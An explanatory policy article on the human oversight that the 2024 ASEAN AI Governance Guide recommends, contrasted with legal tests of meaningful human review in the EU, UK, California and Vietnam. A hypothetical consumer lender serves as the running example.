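# Human Oversight of AI Systems: What the ASEAN Guide Asks For and What It Takes in Practice

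## What the ASEAN Guide is and what it says about human involvement

In human oversight of an AI system, an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and step in to prevent or reduce harm. For example, a loan officer checks a credit model's recommendation before deciding on a loan, or a driver watches the road while the car steers itself. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024, contains Southeast Asia's shared advice on how much oversight a given system needs.

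The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a political and economic union. It had ten member states when the Guide appeared, and Timor-Leste has since joined. All eleven support ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), a policy statement by its digital ministers.

Those ministers endorsed the Guide at a meeting in Singapore that ended on 2 February 2024. Singapore had led the drafting through a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The drafters consulted the member states, ASEAN's outside partners and industry, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, IMDA's page about the body that now coordinates regional AI policy.

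ASEAN deliberately made the Guide voluntary and states that it does not replace any existing or future law. Vietnam has had a binding AI law since 1 March 2026 (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). Because ASEAN has no central legislature and its members differ widely in their capacity to regulate, Kristina Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, judged a voluntary text a better fit for the region than a statute modelled on the European Union's AI Act. She also warned that a text without obligations may have no effect.

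The Guide is mainly for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI in the region, with separate chapters of recommendations for governments. Its scope is narrower than its title suggests, because ASEAN limited it to "traditional" AI, a term that the Guide's list of definitions does not include. A later ASEAN text explains the term as AI that learns from data to do things like classify or recommend, as opposed to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Guide does not keep strictly to this limit. Its examples include rules that Singapore's government wrote for its own products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

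ASEAN also limited the Guide to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This excludes purely military systems, but it is unclear from the wording whether the Guide covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

### Where human involvement comes in

The Guide is based on seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Its practical advice covers four areas: internal governance structures, how much to involve humans in decisions that AI supports, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.

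Human involvement has its own component, where a deployer will find most of the advice. It also appears throughout the principles, with a different purpose in each. Under safety, the purpose is to stop harm as it happens. ASEAN wants precautions that let a human intervene, or let the system safely disengage itself, when the system makes an unsafe decision. Its example is a self-driving car whose driver can easily return to manual driving at any moment. Under fairness, ASEAN offers human checks on algorithms and their outputs as one example of a safeguard against discrimination. These checks are slower because unfair treatment of a group may show up only across many cases, and a person who looks at one file at a time can miss it.

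ASEAN goes furthest in the accountability principle, which calls for human accountability and control in the design, development and deployment of AI systems and makes deployers answerable for the decisions their systems make. This applies to every category of system, so a company is still answerable for an algorithm's individual decisions when no human checks them.

The ASEAN Guide's human-centricity principle covers whether AI benefits people, manipulative interface design and the effect on jobs. Despite its name, it has little to do with human oversight.

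The ASEAN Guide defines a deployer as an entity that uses or implements an AI system, whether its own staff or an outside developer built it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer, and it cannot pass that role back to the vendor. The Guide uses "user" much more loosely, for anyone who interacts with a system and can be affected by its decisions, which could include both the loan officer and the applicant. It does not define human oversight or the person who carries it out, and it uses "involvement", "intervention", "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Involvement is the broadest of these terms and covers any part people play in a decision, including making it. In plain terms, someone who checks individual AI outputs, before or after they take effect, is a reviewer.

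### The three categories

ASEAN sorts human involvement into three broad categories and expects deployers to choose among them after assessing how likely and severe the harm could be.

With a human in the loop, the AI system only recommends and a person makes each decision. In ASEAN's example, a system predicts medical conditions in patients, but the doctor still makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. The person must understand the factors behind the recommendation well enough to judge whether it is accurate, fair and safe, and must take the time to do so. ASEAN also draws attention to how much the output weighs in the decision. A doctor is formally in the loop whether the prediction is one of a dozen inputs or the only one, but relies on it more in the second case.

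With a human over the loop, the system acts and a person supervises. The supervisor can intervene when the system does not behave as intended, meets an unexpected event or threatens to harm someone, and can change its parameters while it runs. An example is a car in "full self-driving" mode whose driver must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. The car keeps going if the driver does nothing, whereas in the doctor example no treatment follows unless the doctor acts.

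With a human out of the loop, the system decides and acts, and nobody can override it. ASEAN's example is an algorithm that recommends products to shoppers based on their past behaviour. No human screens or approves the recommendations first, but the example is milder than the definition because a shop can presumably still withdraw a product or switch the algorithm off. The category makes most sense as a description of individual decisions, which no person is in a position to stop.

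The same software can fall under any of the three, as a hypothetical consumer lender shows. The lender receives 20,000 loan applications a month, and its AI model gives a wrong recommendation in 5% of them. If loan officers read the recommendations and decide every application themselves, they are in the loop. If the model grants and refuses loans while a supervisor watches the results and can halt or reverse a decision, the supervisor is over the loop. If the lender removes that power, its staff are out of the loop. The model makes 1,000 wrong recommendations a month in each case, but the arrangements differ in whether and how staff can keep those errors from affecting applicants.

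Many other texts call the supervisory arrangement "human-on-the-loop" rather than "human-over-the-loop", and neither term has a fixed meaning across the field. When comparing the Guide with a law, a standard or a vendor's brochure, it is more reliable to check whether the system waits for a person before it acts than to compare the terms.

The other problem is that the Guide describes human-in-the-loop in two different ways. In its definition, the system only makes recommendations. Just above that, where the Guide advises this approach for systems with a high severity and probability of harm, it describes humans who "can assume full control of the system" and who judge when its decisions may safely go ahead. The power to assume control sounds more like the driver's role than the doctor's. The definition is stricter and safer to build on, because under it nothing happens until a person has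 decided.

The categories most likely came from Singapore, which published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework*, and a second edition in January 2020. ASEAN cites the second edition in the Guide's first footnote, but only as an example of existing frameworks and without crediting the categories to it. The stronger evidence is that IMDA, which the footnote names as the publisher of the Singapore framework, led the drafting of the Guide.

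### The warning about rubber stamping

ASEAN cautions that, in the first category, a reviewer who works with a highly accurate system gets used to clicking "approve" and then misses the occasional error out of what the Guide calls "muscle memory". ASEAN calls this "automation bias" or "rubber stamping risk". Researchers, who have studied automation bias in experiments, use the term more broadly for the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. In the case the Guide describes, the reviewer may never have looked at that other information.

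At the lender, an officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it will be right 95% of the time and will clear the queue faster than careful colleagues, but will catch none of the 1,000 errors. The officer will see no sign of a problem in a day's work. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but it would also strengthen the habit of accepting recommendations unread, because officers would see more correct cases between errors.

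This warning appears in the Guide under human-in-the-loop, the category ASEAN generally recommends where harm is both likely and severe. ASEAN therefore expects the arrangement meant for the most dangerous systems to weaken with use.

As a remedy, the Guide advises reviewers in the same passage to take "the time and effort" to assess each output rather than accept it for the sake of efficiency. This is sound advice for an individual but thin for an organisation, because the passage gives no figure for how long a review should take or how many cases one person can handle, and no method for checking whether reviewers are still reading. Other parts of the Guide help a little. They say that staff in governance roles should know a system's limitations and how to interpret its outputs, and that deployers should record system and user behaviour for audit whatever level of human intervention they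 choose. Such records could at least show whether an officer is accepting every output within seconds.

This part of the Guide gives two examples, and neither shows a reviewer at work. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, sorts its models into high, medium and low risk and then applies "appropriate monitoring and human oversight", but the Guide doesn't explain what that involves. Singapore's government describes how it grades its language-model products by task and audience. For public-facing products, its example precautions are technical: robustness tests, deliberate attacks by testers, rewards for people who find flaws, and a limit on the rate of queries. These may be sensible, but none has a person review the system's output before it reaches the public.

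### The guide of 2025 and the texts of 2026

ASEAN left generative AI for a second voluntary guide, the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI, which it released for policymakers on 17 January 2025. The definitions, recommendations and practices from the 2024 guide still apply unless otherwise specified, so the three categories carry over to generative systems, and ASEAN adds no new ones.

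The categories can be applied to chatbots, but the fit is imperfect because they concern decisions and a chatbot mostly produces text. An employee who reads a drafted reply before sending it is in the loop. If the chatbot answers customers directly while staff follow the conversations and can intervene, the staff are over the loop.

The 2025 text's additions on oversight mostly concern who holds control. ASEAN repeats its call for human accountability and control, and notes that control over a generative system may shift between developers, deployers and users. The lender, for example, might license a language model from one company, buy the chatbot built on it from another, and let customers type whatever they like. Each party would control something the others do not, and a reviewer at the lender could correct a bad answer but not change the model that produced it. ASEAN proposes working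 towards a common understanding of shared responsibility, modelled on cloud computing, where such frameworks already divide duties between providers and their customers. It leaves how to divide responsibility for AI to future work.

ASEAN names human review once among its recommended deployment practices, as "human moderation", in a list with input and output filters, user training and continuous monitoring. It does not explain there who should moderate or what they should moderate.

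The text also mentions AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. ASEAN lists self-improving agents that work without human oversight and pursue harmful goals among longer-term risks for future consideration. Singapore already has a governance framework for agents. IMDA released it in January 2026, building on the 2019 framework. Hindustan Times reported that organisations are expected to keep human-in-the-loop control effective over time. The new framework is Singapore's own and is not ASEAN advice.

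ASEAN's texts of January 2026 do not change its advice on human involvement. When the digital ministers met in Hanoi that month, they noted that the regional working group on AI was building on both guides, and they welcomed member states' commitment to a new ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN, *Joint Media Statement*, 2026). In the declaration adopted at the meeting, ASEAN promised closer cooperation on AI policy and safety, including shared practices and sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out new systems), without mentioning human oversight. The Guide could still be revised, since ASEAN calls it a living document and expects its sectoral bodies to review it periodically.

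### Fong's assessment

Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, published her study of the Guide in June 2024. She wrote that the Guide's strengths include promoting human involvement, laying the groundwork for regional discussion, and addressing the whole system of people and organisations around AI.

She reasoned that human controls and reasoning during development, testing and monitoring provide checks and balances, which may increase the benefits of AI and reduce its harms. She approved of mechanisms that work like a circuit breaker, letting people take over when a system produces harmful results, and also used the self-driving car as her example. She credited ASEAN with recognizing that these measures require skilled people who understand how AI works and keep up as it changes. Her reservations were mainly about what the recommended measures would cost smaller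 firms.

The Guide was four months old when Fong assessed it, and her argument concerns its design. She offers no evidence that people in these roles catch errors. Her last reason is that human-centredness is an important condition for assigning accountability, with responsibility ultimately resting with the people who intervene. Human involvement can help establish whom to blame, but it doesn't ensure that errors are corrected. For example, a lender can name a responsible officer for every one of its 20,000 decisions in a month when the officers correct nothing.

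## Deciding how much human involvement a system needs

Deployers choose among the three categories using a risk assessment that comes largely from Singapore. The assessment's main chart, which plots the severity of harm against its probability, appeared earlier in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). ASEAN also adapted the assessment template in Annex A of the Guide from that framework's workbook, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). The Singapore texts are worth reading alongside the Guide because they contain worked examples and hints that ASEAN left out.

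### The steps

The deployer starts with the system's purpose. The ASEAN Guide suggests objectives such as more consistent decisions, lower costs or more choice for consumers. The deployer weighs these against the risks, guided by its corporate values and the norms of each country where the system will run. The lender's objective might be to answer applicants within a day. That would be a reason not to have an officer read every file, so the lender should decide early how much speed matters.

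The next step is to work out who could be harmed. ASEAN asks for the probability and severity of harm in question 3.1 of the template, and suggests listing all internal and external stakeholders and the impact on each. The lender's list would include applicants, their families, its loan officers and the company itself. Some harms appear only when many people use the same system, so a list of individual customers could easily miss them. ASEAN's example is a stock recommendation tool whose users all trade in the same direction and make the market more volatile.

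The deployer then estimates how severe and how likely the harm is. ASEAN provides no formula or scale, because it expects the definition of harm and the calculation to vary between sectors. It does list things to consider: effects on people's lives and livelihoods, the integrity of markets, privacy, and how lasting and reversible the harm would be. The deployer places the result in one of four cells on a chart with two axes, severity and probability, each divided into low and high.

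Probability is hard to rate because it depends on whether the deployer considers a single case or a period of use. Each applicant at the lender has a 5% chance of getting a wrong recommendation, which many people would call low. Over a month, though, the model is practically certain to make wrong recommendations, and the lender can expect about 1,000 of them. The ASEAN Guide asks how likely the system is to cause a negative impact, which fits the monthly view better, but it doesn't specify a period or a unit. A deployer that wants a low rating could simply use the figure per case, so the assessment should at least record which figure the deployer used.

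Question 3.2 is the choice of category. Here the ASEAN template offers only the three names and a reminder to consider severity, probability and "other relevant factors". The World Economic Forum workbook has more to offer:

- A human in the loop suits decisions that human judgement can significantly improve, such as the price of a million-dollar commodity bid.
- A human out of the loop suits thousands or millions of very small decisions, such as an airline's forecasts of spare parts.
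- A human over the loop suits systems where staff need to step in only sometimes, for example when the model's statistical confidence falls below a threshold.

The first of these hints is the most valuable. ASEAN's two axes measure how much harm the system could do, and a high score on both doesn't show that a person would make better decisions than the system.

In question 3.3, on what happens after deployment, ASEAN suggests a schedule for retraining the model, performance indicators that alert staff when the model gets worse, and response plans in case the other precautions fail. In question 3.4, it asks how staff will take control of a safety-critical system, or whether the system can safely disengage itself. It suggests, for example, that the model flag uncertain cases for a person to review. This is referral, where only selected cases go to a human reviewer, and a lender could use it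 too.

In the Singapore version, question 3.4 also covered whether the system gives staff enough information to make an informed decision. ASEAN replaced that part with the question about safe disengagement. Deployers would benefit from answering both, because being able to take control is of little use to staff who can't tell what has gone wrong.

Finally, ASEAN asks the deployer to document its assessment, for audits and for answering people who challenge a decision, and to reconsider the objective, the risks and the category as it changes its models. If the lender retrains its model or starts lending to a new group of customers, the 5% error rate may no longer hold, and the category it chose on that basis may no longer be appropriate.

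### Factors beyond severity and probability

PDPC cautioned that severity and probability are generally among the more important factors but not the only ones. ASEAN names several others but does not specify how much weight each should have. The lender example shows how these factors affect an assessment. We assume that its 1,000 wrong recommendations a month consist of 600 wrongful refusals of applicants who would have repaid the loan and 400 wrongful approvals of applicants who will struggle to repay.

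ASEAN asks whether the harm is reversible and, relatedly, whether the person affected can obtain recourse. A refused applicant knows about the refusal and can ask for a second look. Someone who receives a loan they can't afford has no reason to complain at the time, and the mistake shows up months later as missed payments. A good appeals process would therefore make some of the 600 refusals reversible but do almost nothing about the 400 approvals.

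ASEAN's assessment starts by asking about severity, likelihood and the number of people affected, but the number of people has no axis of its own. The deployer has to count it somewhere else, most naturally under severity. One wrongful refusal may be a moderate harm, but a rating based on that single case leaves out that the lender wrongly refuses 600 people a month, or 7,200 a year.

ASEAN also wants deployers to assess all types of users and give special consideration to vulnerable or marginalised people. An average error rate can hide a higher rate for these groups. Suppose that 2,000 of the lender's 20,000 applicants have no credit history, and that the model makes the wrong recommendation for 15% of them. They would receive 300 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations, and the error rate for everyone else would be just under 4%. The lender could reasonably choose closer human involvement for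 those 2,000 applications than for the rest.

How much a lender gains from putting an officer in the loop depends partly on how heavily the decision relies on the AI output rather than other inputs. An officer who sees only the model's score has no independent basis for disagreeing with it, but payslips and bank statements give the officer something to check the recommendation against.

The last factor is whether human involvement is feasible. ASEAN's examples of systems where a human in the loop would be unfeasible or impractical are high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles. Grab, the Singapore-based ride-hailing company, gave PDPC a similar reason for keeping humans out of the loop when it matches drivers with passengers. Its system makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute, so checking each one for even ten seconds would occupy over 800 people at any moment. Grab also judged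 that a poor match does little or no harm to life, which makes infeasibility an acceptable reason for leaving humans out.

The second reason doesn't apply to trading. A faulty trading system can do serious damage, and ASEAN lists market integrity among the factors that make harm severe. Such a system could fall in the worst cell of the chart and still be too fast for the category of human involvement that ASEAN generally recommends there. ASEAN accepts this but doesn't explain what the deployer should do next. The deployer could decide not to deploy the system, or could rely on supervision and automatic limits of the kind that trading systems use. The fact that people can't keep up with the system is no reason to lower its risk rating.

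Cost is more contentious. The Singapore workbook lists operational cost as a factor in choosing a category, while ASEAN's examples of infeasibility involve only speed and practicality. Fong pointed out that compliance costs per employee are highest in the smallest firms, which may have to hire outside consultants for work that larger firms do in-house, and that skilled staff may be scarce. In its advice on governance structures, ASEAN accepts that a dedicated AI committee may be too onerous for a small company. It would be a stretch to read that as permission for a small lender to leave out reviewers whom a large one would need, since applicants face the same harm whatever the lender's size.

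### Where the text leaves the choice open

The ASEAN Guide describes three levels of risk (minimal, medium and high) next to a chart with four cells, but doesn't mark which cells belong to which level. It rates a system as high risk if the severity "and/or" the probability of harm is high. Two paragraphs later, it generally recommends a human in the loop for systems where both are high. The table shows how this wording applies to each cell.

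| Severity of harm | Probability of harm | Risk level | ASEAN's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Minimal | The system may run with minimal human intervention |
| High | Low | High | High human control, no category named |
| Low | High | High | High human control, no category named |
| High | High | High | Human-in-the-loop, in general |

The chart has no cell left for medium risk, although ASEAN advises either full or supervisory human control at that level, depending on the system and the industry. A deployer could make room for a medium level by rating harm on a finer scale than low and high, or it could treat the two mixed cells as medium. The second option looks natural on the chart but contradicts the "and/or".

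The advice for the mixed cells, where only one rating is high, has two possible readings. On the strict reading, high control means a human in the loop, so a person must make each decision in any system with one high rating. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* describes the advice this way, as a human-in-the-loop approach for high-risk systems. On the looser reading, ASEAN reserves the human-in-the-loop category for systems with two high ratings, and a deployer may control the others by different means, including supervision.

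ASEAN wants humans to have enough control over high-risk systems that the systems cannot "independently make decisions with unintended or dangerous outcomes". This doesn't settle how much human involvement is needed, because it could rule out all independent decisions or only the dangerous ones, which a supervisor with the power to stop the system might prevent.

The lender has to pick a reading. Suppose it rates severity as high, because a refusal can affect someone's livelihood, and probability as low, because the model is right 95% of the time. On the strict reading, officers must decide all 20,000 applications. On the looser one, the model may decide them under a supervisor. The lender could claim to follow the Guide either way. Under the strict reading, officers have a chance to correct each of the 1,000 errors before it reaches an applicant. Under the looser one, 600 people a month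 may receive a wrongful refusal before anyone at the lender has looked at their case. If the lender rated probability over a month instead of per application, both ratings would be high and both readings would require a human in the loop.

DBS Bank in Singapore considered the same chart for a model with a serious task, helping to detect money laundering. It chose human-over-the-loop supervision, which left the model free to make decisions about transactions, Computer Weekly reported.

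The "and/or" causes another problem when harm is frequent but trivial. PDPC considered an online shop that recommends food products. It rated severity as low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy, and concluded that no human intervention was necessary, however likely poor recommendations were. Under ASEAN's wording, a recommender that is often wrong would count as high-risk and need tight human control, yet ASEAN itself uses product recommendations as an example of a human out of the loop. ASEAN is therefore very unlikely to have meant the "and/or" to cover such harm, and a deployer can safely base the decision on its low severity.

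The cardiac-arrest predictor that ASEAN describes among its principles is easier to classify. The system shows medical staff which factors, such as age or blood pressure, most influenced its prediction, so that they can make their own decision. A missed arrest can kill the patient, and harm is likely if the hospital uses the system on very ill people, so both readings call for a human in the loop. A hospital with an unusually accurate model might rate the probability of harm as low and place the system in the same cell as the lender. It would still have good reasons to leave the decision to the doctor, because death is irreversible and the doctor can examine the patient.

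The same reasoning favours the strict reading, at least for the lender's refusals. The lender can put different parts of its system into different categories. Suade Labs, a company that helps financial institutions with regulatory reporting, told PDPC that it keeps a human in the loop for its system's results, which take expert knowledge to interpret, but a human over the loop for tuning the model. The lender could likewise have officers decide every application that the model wants to refuse, and let it grant the others under supervision. An officer would then see all 600 wrongful refusals, but the 400 wrongful approvals, which nobody appeals against, would be caught only if a supervisor looked for them.

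Opinions differ on how much this openness matters. Yusuke Tomofuji, a lawyer at One Asia Lawyers, notes that ASEAN neither defines which systems are high-risk nor prohibits any outright, whereas the EU's AI Act does both (Tomofuji (2026), in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*). A commentary published by Fulcrum, a site for analysis of Southeast Asia, considers the approach "highly appropriate" because it allows flexibility while reducing the most serious risks. Some flexibility is unavoidable. Even the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), wants oversight tailored to the context, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people is high and lighter ones where it is lower. But flexibility about how to oversee a system is easier to defend than two incompatible answers about whether a person must decide. Until ASEAN revises the text, a deployer should record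 which reading it followed and why, since the category alone won't show this.

### How organisations in the Guide's cases sort their systems

The Guide includes short accounts from organisations that already grade their AI systems. EY bases its three risk tiers on nine areas, including data, privacy, ethics, performance and compliance, but doesn't explain which tier leads to which category of human involvement.

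Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate with businesses in power, banking and food, assesses the risk of an AI system before developing it and again before deploying it. The assessments focus on how the system's decisions affect individuals, and the company uses the results to choose the level of human involvement. A management committee must also vet all AI-related processes and decisions. This presumably means decisions about AI projects, since a committee of senior executives could not vet every output.

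The Singapore government grades its language-model products by risk, according to the Smart Nation Group. It rates tools for productivity and language as lower-risk than tools that retrieve facts, and products for internal use as lower-risk than those for the public. Teams can experiment without approval, but a central working group must approve a product before outsiders test it and again before full release. Users are largely responsible for checking individual answers, and they see on-screen reminders to double-check what the system generates.

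The example from Singapore's Ministry of Education comes closest to describing what people do. The ministry's learning system recommends material to each student, while teachers follow progress on a dashboard, step in where necessary and add their own recommendations.

All four accounts describe procedures, but none reports how many wrong outputs people caught, how often they overrode the system, or whether the procedures reduced harmful errors in the riskier tiers. A fifth organisation, the health technology company UCARE.AI, reports that its system predicts hospital bills with 82% accuracy, but not how many of the errors its staff or the hospitals corrected.

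## Tests of meaningful oversight in law and research

A deployer can put a person in the loop and still leave every decision to the machine. Suppose a loan officer at the hypothetical lender sees only each applicant's score and whether it is above or below the lender's cut-off for a loan. The officer clicks "approve" to confirm the resulting loan or refusal, then opens the next case.

This officer formally decides every application in the queue, but each applicant would get the same answer as now if the lender replaced the officer with a script that clicked the same button. Trying harder would barely help, because nothing on the screen shows which recommendations are wrong.

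Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it. The officer is in that position. The illusion can also mislead applicants, since someone who believes a person has read their file has less reason to ask for a second look.

Several laws contain tests of what a human must be able to do, or must actually do, beyond signing off on a decision, but the tests serve different purposes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems however the deployer organises its work. Data protection laws mostly give people extra rights when no human is really involved in a decision, so deployers have a reason to claim that one was.

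### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The lender's model would therefore be high-risk if it scored applicants in the EU, and adding an officer would not change that.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that gives the people assigned to oversee it five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate":

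- They can understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions. The officer sees one score at a time and would not notice if the model began to score a whole group of applicants too low.
- They can remain aware of automation bias. A training course could give the officer this awareness, though awareness may not change what the officer does.
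- They can interpret the output correctly. The officer knows that a score is below the cut-off, but not what risk of default it stands for or what lowered it.
- They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. This depends on whether the screen has a second button and whether the lender lets officers use it.
- They can intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. A single officer probably can't halt the model, but the lender could give that power to a supervisor.

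At best, then, the officer has the second and fourth abilities. But Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, and an officer could have all five abilities without using any. The provider could meet all of the article's requirements while the officer kept confirming scores without reading them.

Article 26 closes part of that gap by placing duties on the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An officer with ten years in lending may well be competent and trained, but the lender would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support when it has given the officer no payslips or bank statements. The article doesn't define support or set a minimum time per case, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources.

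The article also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record when the officer opened and closed each case, they could expose the officer's habit by showing approvals that took two seconds. Lenders that comply with EU rules on internal governance in financial services thereby meet the monitoring duty.

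The five abilities only make checking possible, but the Act requires people to check when AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where double verification is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

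The lender does not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

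If a high-risk system is on the market before these duties start to apply to it, it must meet them only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A lender that installs its model in 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 for years.

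### GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested that organisations planning oversight take cues from the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

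The EU's data protection authorities, working together as the Article 29 Working Party, rejected a literal reading of "solely" in guidelines they revised in February 2018. Under that reading, one click by an officer would take a decision outside the article. According to the guidelines, a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

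The officer fails this test, even with full authority to overrule the model, because someone who sees only a score has not considered the relevant data. The lender would have to treat its refusals as solely automated, find an exception that covers them, and offer the safeguards.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to the organisation that produces a score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores for how likely a person is to meet future payments. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions itself because its customers decided whether to lend.

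The Court disagreed and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's step counted as the decision, the applicant could not use the right to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the bank would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

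If an outside agency supplies the score, the officer has nothing else to base a decision on, so the agency has almost certainly made an automated decision and needs a legal basis for it. If the lender calculates the score itself, there is no third party and the ruling does not apply directly. But under the ruling's reasoning, the lender would still find it hard to present the score as only preparation for the officer's decision.

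The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much, and the rate at which officers agree with the model is an ambiguous measure. The model is right in 95% of cases, so an ideal officer who read every file and corrected every error would agree with it 95% of the time, compared with 100% for an officer who confirms everything. A court or regulator that saw only high agreement could easily mistake careful work for rubber stamping, so it would also need to know what the officers looked at.

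The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a separate package on data law. Lenders should check the wording in force before relying on any of the exceptions.

### The UK and California

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026.

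The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's finances. Credit scoring is profiling, and the officer relies on nothing else, so the officer would very probably fail the test. The case is less clear for an officer who glanced at a payslip before confirming the score. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

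Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK law now generally permits solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health data. The lender could keep the officer's current routine, provided it told applicants about the automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Only applicants who asked for a meaningful review would then get one. As with any appeal, that would do almost nothing about the 400 wrongful approvals a month.

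California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which happens when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must do three things:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
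- review and analyse the output along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The lender could fix the first and third points with a training course and a change to the officer's job description, but not the second, because the officer never sees the other information. The definition also requires the person to review and analyse that information, so putting payslips on the screen would not be enough if the officer ignored them.

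The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. They must then notify people before using the technology, explain its role on request, and let people opt out unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Lending counts as a significant decision under the rules, but California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. Many lenders would therefore be largely outside the rules, and the definition will matter more to employers and landlords.

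### Vietnam and the rest of ASEAN

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia. One of its basic principles is to maintain human oversight of "all decisions and actions" of AI systems and the ability to intervene in them, according to the government's English translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Read literally, this rules out the ASEAN Guide's human-out-of-the-loop category. A Hanoi shop that recommends products by algorithm, for example, would at least have to keep the ability to intervene.

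The specific duties in Vietnam's law apply to high-risk systems and are divided between providers and deployers, as in the EU. Article 14 of Vietnam's law requires providers to design these systems so that humans can oversee them and intervene, and deployers to ensure that people can intervene during use. A decree that took effect on 1 May 2026 adds that providers must include human oversight in their risk management and that deployers must maintain it (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree*, 2026). Unlike the EU's Article 14, Vietnam's law does not list what an overseer must understand or be able to do.

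The law also prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the human oversight mechanisms it provides for. A lender that recorded reviews that never took place might well breach this prohibition. It is harder to say whether the officer would, since the officer did open each file and click. The law is more explicit for public bodies. An AI system may not replace the authority of the official who decides, and that official is responsible for reviewing the system's results.

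Two descriptions of the official list of high-risk systems suggest that a lender could avoid these high-risk duties if its officers independently approve each loan. According to Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), the list has, since 15 August 2026, included AI used for credit scoring and automated lending decisions "without independent approval by credit officers". The government's summary, Thuy Dung's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026), mentions only systems that automatically make credit decisions.

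The classification therefore depends on what "independent" means. On the natural reading, an officer who sees only the score can't approve a loan independently of the model, so the system is high-risk. A lender could argue that independence only means the officer is free to disagree. If regulators accepted that, the lender could add a nominal reviewer and easily avoid the assessment that the law requires before a high-risk system goes into service. Adding such a reviewer would not help the lender under the EU's AI Act.

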